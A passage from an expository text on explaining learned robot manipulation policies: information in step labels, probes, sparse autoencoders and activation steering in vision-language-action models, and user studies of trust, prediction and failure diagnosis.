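| LIBERO-Plus | 86.9% | 70.8% |
| VLABench | 53.2% | 40.9% |

There was no text at run time, so it cannot have guided these actions. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* attributes the gain to training on the text, which shapes the network's internal representation of the scene. Training on step labels could improve performance in the same way, even if the sub-policy ignores the labels at run time. To find out whether the sub-policy uses them, a developer has to change the labels given to a single trained model, since two models with different training may differ in many other ways.

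In a separate experiment with a model that did write before acting, describing the movement raised success on VLABench by 4.1 points from a base of 19.0 per cent, and giving a path of points in the image raised it by 4.8. Naming the current subtask lowered success by 0.6 points, although subtask names did help when combined with both other kinds of text. A developer who chooses text only for performance may therefore choose movement commands, which tell the operator where the arm is going but not which step it is performing.

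ERVLA can still generate reasoning text if someone turns that option on. But if the robot acts without generating it and a separate query produces the text on the operator's screen, that text is only a post-hoc explanation.

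## What a named step leaves unexplained

Suppose the microwave robot passes every test with replaced labels, so that the label "pick up the bread" makes the arm pick up the bread. An operator can then tell from the label why the arm is reaching for the bread and not for the door, but not how the arm will move. The movement can fail in many ways even when the robot has chosen the right step.

### Three bits and 750 numbers

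A label chosen from eight steps carries at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, and less if the choice was predictable. If the selector gives one step a probability of 0.93 and each of the other seven 0.01, the label carries about 0.56 bits on average.

A five-second step at 25 Hz contains 125 commands. If each command has six numbers, three for the gripper's position and three for its rotation, the step contains 750 numbers. At 8 bits per number, that makes 6,000 bits, 2,000 times the label's maximum of 3 bits. This exaggerates the gap, because consecutive commands are usually similar. But even if five points along the path were enough to reconstruct the movement, they would take 30 numbers, or 240 bits, which is still 80 times the label's maximum.

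The sub-policy uses the image to fill in what the step's label leaves out. An operator who sees the bread can guess roughly where the gripper will go, but neither the image nor the label shows how the sub-policy determines the height, angle and timing of the grasp.

### Failures under a correct label

The screen may correctly show "pick up the bread" while the slice slips out of the fingers as the arm lifts it, the fingers close too hard and crush it, or the gripper comes in at the wrong angle and pushes it off the plate. The log of step labels could be identical in all three cases, although each needs a different fix.

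Watching the arm doesn't always show why a step failed either. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, give the example of a gripper that closes short of a bowl. The policy may have located the bowl incorrectly, or it may have started to close the gripper too early, and the movement would look the same in both cases.

### Dividing the steps further

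One remedy is to use finer steps, for example by dividing "pick up the bread" into moving above the bread, turning the gripper, lowering it, closing the fingers and lifting. If the bread slips, a developer could then at least tell from the log whether it slipped while the fingers were closing or during the lift.

However, if the five parts always follow in the same order, their names add no information about what the robot will do next, and only their start times are new. There are about 9.4 million ways to place four boundaries among 125 commands, so the timing carries at most about 23 bits, a tenth of the 240 bits in the simplified path.

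The costs grow faster than the benefit. The following figures are invented, for a task of eight steps and 80 demonstrations, with each step divided into five:

| | 8 steps | 40 finer steps |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries to mark in the demonstrations | 560 | 3,120 |
| Chance that every label in a run is right, at 98% per label | 85% | 45% |
| Time to read each label | 5 seconds | 1 second |

The second row assumes that errors are independent and that finer steps are as easy to recognise as coarse ones. Finer steps are probably harder to recognise. The pouring robot, for example, recognised its fill states less reliably than its four broader phases. Adults normally read about four words per second, so an operator who read every four-word label would have no time left to look at the arm.

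Very fine steps also fail to explain why the robot is moving. An RT-H command such as "move arm forward" is one of more than 2,500 possible phrases, so it can carry about 11 bits of information, but it doesn't include the purpose of the movement.

### Finding words inside the network

A developer can instead keep the coarse steps and look inside the sub-policy. Each layer of a neural network outputs lists of numbers called activations. Most of these numbers have no obvious meaning by themselves. Researchers have begun to interpret them in vision-language-action models, mostly with methods developed for language models.

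Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, look for words in the network's fixed weights. Part of each layer computes

output = Σ f_i(x) · w_i

where x is the layer's input, each w_i is a list of numbers that stays the same after training, and f_i(x) determines how strongly the network uses it for this input. Each w_i has the same length as the list that the model finally converts into scores for words. The team can therefore convert w_i into word scores in the same way and read off the highest-scoring words. For one list in the robot model π0, a predecessor of π0.5, they include "tough", "strength" and "strongest".

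The team examined ten randomly chosen lists from each layer of π0 and of the vision-language model it was built from. They counted a list as interpretable if at least 4 of its top 30 words or codes had something in common. Interpretable lists were about equally common in both models, so robot training had not erased the vocabulary, even though π0 outputs only actions. Codes for robot actions also appeared among the top entries in every layer, most often in the last.

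These words show what a list would contribute to a sentence, but its effect on an arm may be different. To test this, Häon and colleagues used **activation steering**. They chose a group of lists with related words, such as "fast" and "quickly", and held their strengths f_i constant while the robot worked. In simulation with OpenVLA, steering with "fast" groups moved the gripper 28 per cent further on average than steering with "slow" groups. The effect ranged from practically none to large, depending on the size of the group and the strength of the steering.

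The experiments also included π0-FAST, a variant of π0, on a physical arm. The training data included 75 demonstrations of putting a toy penguin in a basket, in which people had carried the penguin at three different, unlabelled heights under the same instruction. Steering with six lists related to "low" produced the lowest paths, while steering with six random lists had little effect. Adding "low" to the instruction had less effect than steering.

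But steering with "high" made little difference. In a second task, with a toy seal, steering with "slow" reduced the speed, but "fast" did not increase it. Häon and colleagues suggest that the model may already treat its normal movement as high and fast. In the speed test, the arm carried out only the unsteered actions while the team recorded what the steered model would have done at each moment, so the test doesn't show whether a steered robot would still deliver the seal. The "slow" group also included lists for "safe", and the team warns that a group may mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", so a developer who wanted the robot to handle the bread more gently could get one that hesitates above it.

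### Readable information and a fault further on

A **linear probe** tests whether a developer can read a particular fact, such as the distance from the gripper to the bread, from a layer's activations. The developer records the activations x for many images where the fact is known and trains a weighted sum v · x + c to predict it. If the predictions are accurate on new recordings, the layer contains the information in a simple form. The probe does not change the robot's behaviour, so it can't show whether later layers use the information.

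*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) applied probes and several other methods to five vision-language-action models and one policy without language, in more than 420,000 runs, nearly all simulated. In each model with language, a probe identified the kind of instruction the model had received, such as a correct, empty or negated one, with over 99 per cent accuracy. But when told not to do a task, π0.5 still completed it in 29 of 30 attempts, even though its activations distinguished negated instructions from correct ones.

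A developer who finds information intact at one point in the network can look for the fault further on. Grant and colleagues apply this reasoning to π0.5, which often fails when someone moves an object. Another team had blamed changes in the part of the network that processes images. Grant's team argues that the model's grounding is intact, because it is "over 99% decodable", and that the fault must lie later, on the way to the action.

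The argument is logically valid, but the 99 per cent figure is for recognising the instruction, not for locating the object. In π0.5's action expert, which generates movements, a probe for the physical state explained only 45 per cent of the variation. A more direct test would be to train a probe for the object's position and apply it to runs where the object has been moved. If the probe gave the right position while the arm went to the old one, the fault would lie after the probed layer.

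The team also looked for the fault using **activation injection**, recording the activations in the last two of the action expert's 18 layers during one task and pasting them in during another. In 99.6 per cent of 1,968 simulated episodes, the arm's movements resembled the recorded task more than the current one. In a test on a physical arm, they moved the object by 10 to 15 cm once the recording was made, and the arm went to the object's old position in all 50 attempts.

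Much of this result follows from the method, so it is weaker evidence that the policy memorises positions than it appears. The last two layers come just before the action, and the team found that pasting them in together with the recorded random starting values reproduces the recorded action exactly. An arm that repeats its recorded actions will reach for the old position. Without the injection, the policy did go to the moved object. The experiment shows that these layers are enough to determine the movement, but not that the policy normally ignores where the object is.

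Grant and colleagues replaced π0.5's instruction with meaningless filler words of the same length, and the robot completed the intended task in only 12 of 150 attempts. They computed the average difference between the activations for the true instruction and for the filler, and added it to the activations at one early layer of the model's vision-language part. The robot then succeeded in 113 of 150 attempts, compared with 6 after a random change of the same size and 139 with the true instruction. At that layer, the difference both represents the goal and influences which task the robot carries out.

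### Splitting activations into features

A developer can use a probe only for facts they have thought of in advance. A **sparse autoencoder** looks for meaningful components without being given a list of facts. It approximates the activations x as a sum of learned directions u_i, called features:

x ≈ b + Σ α_i · u_i

Here b is a fixed starting point and α_i is the strength of feature i. Ahmed and colleagues use a version in which training minimises the error of this approximation plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths, so most strengths are zero at any moment. For one layer of OpenVLA with 4,096 activations, they learned 16,384 features, of which about 50 were active at a time.

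Each feature is named by a fixed rule instead of someone's impression of the video. Possible names include states, such as "bowl grasped", and decisions, such as "gripper closing next". A feature keeps its name only if the named fact is true at least 90 per cent of the times the feature is active, including in new episodes. The feature must also be active in at least 5 per cent of the cases where the fact is true, which is a lenient requirement because the feature can miss up to 95 per cent of them.

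An accurate approximation of a network's activations can still omit information needed to control the arm. Grant and colleagues trained one version on activations averaged over the 50 actions that π0.5 plans at a time. It reproduced more than 95 per cent of the variation, but when they put its output back into the network, success fell from 89.9 to 3.3 per cent. A version that handled each action separately kept success at 81.3 per cent. The averaging had removed the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing.

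### A feature that pushes the other way

Ahmed and colleagues tested whether OpenVLA acts on its named features by fixing one feature at a high value during simulated runs. For 12 of 14 directions of movement, the share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25 per cent to at least 92 per cent. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. For these 12 directions, the name describes both when the feature is active and what it does.

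In π0.5, the same test had the opposite result. One feature was active when the arm was about to move in the +x direction. When the team fixed this feature at a high value, the share of steps towards +x fell from 36 to 6 per cent, compared with 48 per cent when they used random features. The other features of this kind that they checked also pointed against the movements they predicted. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the name is still right, because it identifies the quantity through which the policy acts. But a developer who wants to correct the robot also needs to know whether raising the feature makes the movement more or less likely.

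Removing a feature can also give misleading results. When Grant and colleagues removed single features, success did not change in 28 to 92 per cent of the combinations of concept and task, depending on the model. Their explanation is that concepts are spread over several features, so the others can compensate. A feature may therefore contribute to a movement even if removing it changes nothing. In another test, they removed the directions that probes had used to predict the upcoming action, and the robots failed. This would be good evidence that the network needs those directions if the robots still worked after the same number of random directions were removed.

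### Inside "pick up the bread"

In a hierarchy, these tools could help explain what the step label does not. Suppose the label is correct, but the feature for "gripper closing next" is active while the feature for "gripper near the bread" is not. The developer would have reason to suspect that the sub-policy selected the closing action too early, and would look at its training data rather than the selector's. The label would also let the developer compare the features with those in successful runs of the same step. This comparison would be fairer because a closing gripper is normal while the robot is picking up bread but not while it is pressing start.

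Ahmed and colleagues come close to this with a monitor that compares named features with their usual pattern in successful runs. On four simulated tasks with π0.5, the monitor scored a failed run higher than a successful one 99.1 per cent of the time. On a physical robot that had to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, the best version caught 8 of 11 failures, typically two seconds before the operator stopped the arm, and raised one false alarm.

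Explaining the failures was harder than detecting them. A language model turned the record of features into a short note, which identified the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases with OpenVLA. A simple mechanical rule applied to the same record did about as well, so the team attributes the errors to the limited list of concepts rather than to the language model. The lenient naming rule may also contribute. If the feature for "bowl grasped" stays inactive, the policy may have failed to register the grasp, or the feature may have failed to detect it.

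A longer list of concepts won't supply information that the network never receives. In these experiments, OpenVLA received a camera image and an instruction, but no force measurements. If the bread begins to slip behind the fingers, where the camera can't see it, no probe or feature can reveal the slip until it appears in the image.

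## Whether the explanations help people

In *A tale of two explanations*, Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019) built a robot that measures force and chooses its steps partly with readable rules learned from demonstrations. They showed people the robot's steps, the forces it measured, or both, and tested how much those people trusted the robot and how well they could predict its actions.

### A robot that opens medicine bottles

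Some medicine bottles have safety caps that a person has to push down or pinch before twisting, and a video barely shows how hard the person presses. The demonstrators therefore wore a glove with 26 force sensors and 15 motion sensors that recorded the pose of the hand. The force sensors were made of a material whose electrical resistance changes under pressure. Edmonds and colleagues collected 64 demonstrations: 29 with an ordinary cap, 23 with a push-and-twist cap and 12 with a pinch-and-twist cap. The training data included the starting point of each step and a label for the step, such as "grasp", "push" or "twist".

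From these sequences of labels, an algorithm learned a **grammar**, a set of rules that determines which sequences of steps are possible and how probable each one is. Some rules put steps in a fixed order, and others offer alternatives. If x_i stands for a demonstrated sequence and X for all of them, the algorithm searches for a grammar G with a high value of

p(G | X) ∝ e^(−α‖G‖) · Π p(x_i | G)

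where ‖G‖ is the size of the grammar and α is a constant. The first factor favours small grammars, and the second favours grammars that make the demonstrated sequences probable. In a small example from the paper, the robot grasps the cap, then pushes it with probability 0.6 or pinches it with probability 0.4, then twists and pulls. A person can read these rules, but the grammar doesn't take into account what is happening at the gripper.

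A neural network called the force model estimates the probability of each possible next step from the current step and eight numbers that summarize the sensor readings. It compresses 80 measurements from the glove into these eight numbers, and converts four measurements from the robot (the position of the gripper and the force in three directions) into the same eight. The robot's gripper has fewer fingers than a hand, so its readings look very different from the glove's. To train the network to convert them, the team paired human and robot recordings in which the same step had succeeded.

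The combined version chooses the step that is most probable given the grammar, the steps so far and the current forces. Suppose the robot has grasped the cap, and the force model gives "push" a probability of 0.2, "pinch" 0.7 and "twist" 0.1 (invented numbers). Multiplying these by the probabilities in the example grammar gives 0.12 for "push", 0.28 for "pinch" and 0 for "twist", which the grammar does not allow at this point. The robot would pinch the cap, although pushing is more probable under the grammar alone. The actual program does this kind of calculation over whole sequences.

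The grammar and the force model together form the selector. The robot learned from people when to push, but the team designed the movement for each step by hand, so there are no learned sub-policies.

### Which version opened the most bottles

Edmonds and colleagues tested the grammar alone, the force model alone and the combination. Each version made 31 attempts on each of five bottles, two of which had not appeared in the demonstrations. The combination did best on every bottle. The paper charts the success rates without printing the percentages, but it does report statistical tests:

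| Comparison | χ² | P |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against grammar alone | 10.09 | 0.0015 |
| Combination against force model alone | 13.01 | below 0.001 |
| Grammar alone against force model alone | 0.13 | 0.72 |

If these tests pooled the 155 attempts by each version, the combination can't have been more than about 20 percentage points ahead of either component. The grammar and the force model performed about equally well overall. The grammar was slightly better on the demonstrated bottle without a lock, and the force model was better on the one with the pinch lock. On the new bottles, the force model's performance dropped while the grammar's held up.

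### Five displays and 150 people

Edmonds and colleagues recruited 163 students, excluded 13 who failed a test on reading the force display, and divided the remaining 150 into five groups. Every group watched the same two videos, one of the robot opening a bottle and one of it failing to. The groups differed only in the explanation that came with the videos. Afterwards, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted or believed that the robot could open a medicine bottle.

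They then watched a new, successful run without any explanation. The video stopped after each step, and they chose the next step from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time.

| Explanation | Average trust | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 48.1% |
| Steps, shown live | 81.9 | 64.1% |
| Forces, shown live as colours on a picture of the gripper | 75.7 | 54.1% |
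| Steps and forces, both live | 82.6 | 64.4% |
| Written summary after the run | 70.1 | 59.3% |

The two groups that saw the steps live trusted the robot more than the groups that got no explanation or a written summary. Those two groups and the summary group all predicted the robot's next step better than the group with no explanation. The force display alone made no detectable difference to trust or prediction.

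The evidence that explanations improve prediction is stronger than the evidence that they raise trust. Five groups make ten possible pairs, so some differences could look significant by chance. Edmonds and colleagues used the usual threshold of P = 0.05 for each pair. A strict correction for ten comparisons would lower the threshold to 0.005. The improvements in prediction from the two live step displays would still be significant (P = 0.004 and 0.002), but none of the differences in trust would be.

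Edmonds and colleagues conclude that the components that raise trust most need not be the ones that contribute most to performance. Adding the force model to the grammar clearly helped the robot open bottles, but adding the force display to the step display raised trust by only 0.7 points and correct predictions by 0.3 percentage points. This shows that a component can improve the robot's performance a great deal even when displaying it adds little to people's trust or their ability to predict the robot's actions. The study doesn't show that people preferred the weaker component, because the grammar and the force model did equally well on their own.

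The form of the display may be partly responsible, because participants may have found coloured patches harder to use than named steps. They also had to answer the prediction question by naming a step, and those who saw the step display had just learned the names. The force display might have helped more if participants had been asked whether the gripper was about to slip. A developer who kept only the displays that raise trust would remove the force display, and an operator could no longer see why the robot pinched a cap when the grammar favoured pushing it.

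### Trust, prediction and repair

Edmonds and colleagues treat correct prediction as a second measure of trust, assuming that people trust a robot more if they can predict what it will do. Their results give a reason to measure prediction and trust separately. The group with the written summary had the lowest average trust, but predicted 11 percentage points more steps correctly than the group with no explanation. An operator might also correctly predict that the microwave robot is about to drop the bread and distrust it for that reason.

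Explanations that help people predict a robot's actions may not help them diagnose or repair its failures. A person who can list the steps for opening a bottle may not know why the cap stayed on. Edmonds and colleagues did not test diagnosis or repair, and they asked participants to predict a successful run.

Trust is the hardest of these outcomes to interpret, because more trust is not always better. Sanneman and Shah (2020), in *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots*, argue that explanations should align trust with what the robot can do. Otherwise, people may rely on a robot when they shouldn't or leave a useful one idle. In the bottle study, all five groups saw the same success and the same failure, so the robot was equally reliable for each group. The step display raised average trust from about 72 to 82, but the study doesn't show which rating was more accurate.

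People can also trust a robot that performs badly. *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025) describes a study with 80 people in which the robot's competence and attentiveness varied. Many participants lost confidence when the robot performed poorly, but 30 per cent still reported high trust. One of them said the robot was probably right because it was "very technological".

Explanations that people like may not correct such misplaced trust. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022) had 286 people answer questions with advice from a virtual agent, which gave one of seven kinds of explanation or none. People who rated the agent as more explainable also tended to trust it more. But the researchers had prepared all the explanations themselves, so this trust can't have depended on whether the explanations were faithful to a model's reasoning. Silva and colleagues also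 cite an earlier experiment in which people agreed with a decision tool more often when it gave explanations, even if it was wrong. They found no such change in how often people followed the advice in their own study, so explanations do not always cause this problem.

One way to measure whether trust is accurate is to ask for a probability. Let q be the probability that a person gives for the next step succeeding, and let y be 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The error is

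(q − y)²

Suppose a robot picks up the bread in 60 per cent of attempts, and an operator estimates its chance of success before each one. Always answering 90 per cent gives an average squared error of 0.33, and always answering 60 per cent gives 0.24. If the display lets the operator answer 90 per cent before every success and 10 per cent before every failure, the error falls to 0.01. In this example, a useful explanation lowers the operator's trust whenever the robot is about to fail.

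A hierarchy makes it easier to ask such questions about each step separately. Sanneman and Shah distinguish local trust, in a particular function or situation, from global trust in the whole system. An operator might reasonably trust the microwave robot to open the door but not to pick up the bread, and a single rating from 0 to 100 would not show that difference.

### Naming the cause of a failure

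LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive or Proactive?*, tested whether people could diagnose failures. Their wheeled robot had to pick up a screw with its arm and put it in a container called a caddy. In each of three scenarios it failed for a different reason: the screw bin was empty, someone moved the bin, or the caddy was out of reach. In an online study, 186 people watched one video of each failure, each with a different kind of explanation:

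- The **basic** message stated only that the robot could not complete its task.
- The **reactive** explanation came after the failure and named the subgoal and the action that had failed, for example that the robot could not pick up the screw because it could not detect one.
- The **proactive** explanation came as soon as the robot detected that a condition for success did not hold. It named that condition and the subgoal that the robot would not be able to achieve.

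After each video, participants chose the cause of the failure from a list. The table shows how many chose correctly, in per cent:

| Failure | Basic | Reactive | Proactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screw bin empty | 24 | 38 | 63 |
| Screw bin moved | 59 | 57 | 73 |
| Caddy out of reach | 33 | 39 | 81 |

The reactive explanation consists of step names, so an operator would learn about as much from it as from a log of step labels. It raised the average over the three failures only from 39 to 45 per cent. When the bin was empty, people were correctly told that the robot could not detect a screw, but not why. After reading this, 52 per cent wrongly concluded that the bin contained screws the robot had failed to detect, compared with 5 per cent after reading the basic message.

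Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, rose from 3.66 with the basic message to 4.08 with the reactive explanation and 4.47 with the proactive one, although the robot ran into a failure in every video. People were also more confident in their diagnoses with the reactive explanation than with the basic message, though the diagnoses were only slightly better on average. Some of the extra trust in the proactive version may be justified, because a robot that recognises a problem before acting is safer to work with. LeMasurier and colleagues recommend proactive systems partly because higher trust should lead more people to adopt robots, but people's diagnoses are a better reason to recommend them.

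The proactive explanation came earlier and also contained more information, so the study can't separate the effects of timing and content. A late explanation that named the failed condition might have worked just as well. Participants only had to select a cause, which is easy if the robot has just named it. They did not have to refill the bin or move the caddy, so the study did not test whether they could fix the problem.

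### Effects that change with experience

An explanation may help most while a robot is still unfamiliar. Rosenthal and Carter (2020), in *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot*, had 60 people play the computer game Snake while watching a small robot cross a map. Participants had to press a button if the robot entered certain squares. Half learned beforehand that the robot was supposed to avoid those squares. The researchers measured trust by behaviour, reasoning that people who trust the robot can pay more attention to the game.

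In the first two of three trials, people with the explanation pressed more keys and lost the game less often than people without it. By the third trial, the difference had disappeared. The evidence for this pattern is modest, because the comparisons within individual trials were not statistically significant. The maps also came in the same order for everyone, so something about the third map could have caused the change. Rosenthal and Carter think that people without the explanation had learned how the robot behaved. If so, a study with two or three videos may overestimate how much an explanation will help an operator who uses the robot every day.

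The questionnaires showed no overall effect of the explanation on trust, but they did show an effect on how people judged errors. People who had learned which squares the robot was supposed to avoid, and then saw it enter one, gave higher ratings for "the robot was malfunctioning" than people who saw no error. Ratings from people who saw an error without the explanation fell in between. An explanation can therefore help people recognise a fault by giving them a standard for judging the robot.

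The benefit can also take time to appear. *When Robots Say No* (Hunt, 2025) reports on a firefighting game in which a robot teammate declined to help the player immediately. The 38 participants' trust in the robot fell by a similar amount whether or not it gave a reason, but recovered better over time when it gave one.

### Feeling able to predict a robot

Researchers often write their own questions about whether people understand a robot, which makes studies hard to compare. *Measuring transparency in intelligent robots* (Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues, 2025) introduces a standard 26-statement questionnaire, developed using answers from 1,223 people in English, German and Italian. It gives separate scores for how hard the robot is to understand, how well it explains itself and how predictable it seems. Participants rate statements such as "It is easy for me to foresee the robot's future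 actions".

The questionnaire measures whether people feel they can foresee what the robot will do, and one of the team's own experiments shows why this differs from testing their predictions. The team showed 322 people pictures of a robot heading for a charging station, and varied how well it explained itself and how predictable it was. Better explanations raised the predictability score more than greater predictability did. Explanation quality accounted for 12 per cent of the variation left after allowing for the other factors, and predictability for 7 per cent. The explanations may have helped people foresee what the robot would do, but nobody checked their predictions. Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that transparency can lead to too much trust.

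Of the robots in these four studies, only the bottle-opening one learned from demonstrations:

| Study | Source of the robot's behaviour | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Edmonds and colleagues | Choice of steps learned from demonstrations, movements designed by hand | Trust and correct predictions |
| LeMasurier and colleagues | Hand-made behaviour tree | Trust and correct diagnoses |
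| Rosenthal and Carter | Fixed paths | Trust, attention and detection of errors |
| Angelopoulos and colleagues | Pictures and videos designed for the study | Trust and perceived transparency |

The claim that the pouring robot's graph increases trust has not been tested. CoBT's pilot study measured effort and ease of use. The typed corrections in RT-H come closest to repairing a learned policy, but the tests did not measure whether the displayed phrase helped the operator find the fault.

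### A design for a better study

A study with the microwave robot could measure prediction, diagnosis and repair together. The team would first replace the step labels, as in the earlier tests, to find out which labels control the arm. Otherwise nobody would know whether the display was accurate. Participants would then watch the same runs in three randomly assigned groups:

| Group | What appears beside the video |
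|---|---|
| No explanation | Nothing |
| Accurate explanation | The step that controls the arm and the reason the selector chose it |
| Misleading explanation | Equally fluent steps and reasons, some of them false |

The misleading explanation should be right in most successful runs and wrong around the failures, because people would quickly learn to ignore one that was always wrong. If trust rises as much in the group that sees it as in the group that sees the accurate explanation, people are responding to the presence of a display rather than its content. The team would have to tell participants about the deception afterwards.

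About half the runs should fail because of faults the team has introduced. For example, the team could end a step too early, change a concept score so that the selector chooses the wrong step, or use a sub-policy trained on too few grasps.

**Prediction.** The team would stop the video at several points, including just before failures. Participants would name the next step and estimate the probability that the current one will succeed. The team would score these estimates with the squared error above. The probability matters because a person can name a step just by reading it off the screen. The team should also ask some questions without the display, as in the bottle study, to test what people have learned from it.

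Participants would choose the cause of each failure, with "not sure" as an option, and then choose a repair, such as changing the rule that ends the step, correcting the concept model or collecting more grasps. The team could try all nine combinations of three faults and three repairs on the robot beforehand, 50 times each, and score each participant's chosen repair by how much it improved the success rate. This test would suit developers. For operators, a better measure would be whether they stop the arm before it does damage, and how often they stop it unnecessarily.

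Participants would rate their trust in each step separately, before and after seeing the explanations, and the team would compare these ratings with the robot's actual success rates. The team would repeat the measurements over several sessions and vary the order of the runs, so that run order could not explain a fading effect.

The study would need more people than the bottle experiment, which had 30 in each group. The team would need about 170 people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in correct diagnoses from 45 to 60 per cent, if each person made one diagnosis. With 30 in each group, the study would miss a real improvement of that size almost four times out of five.
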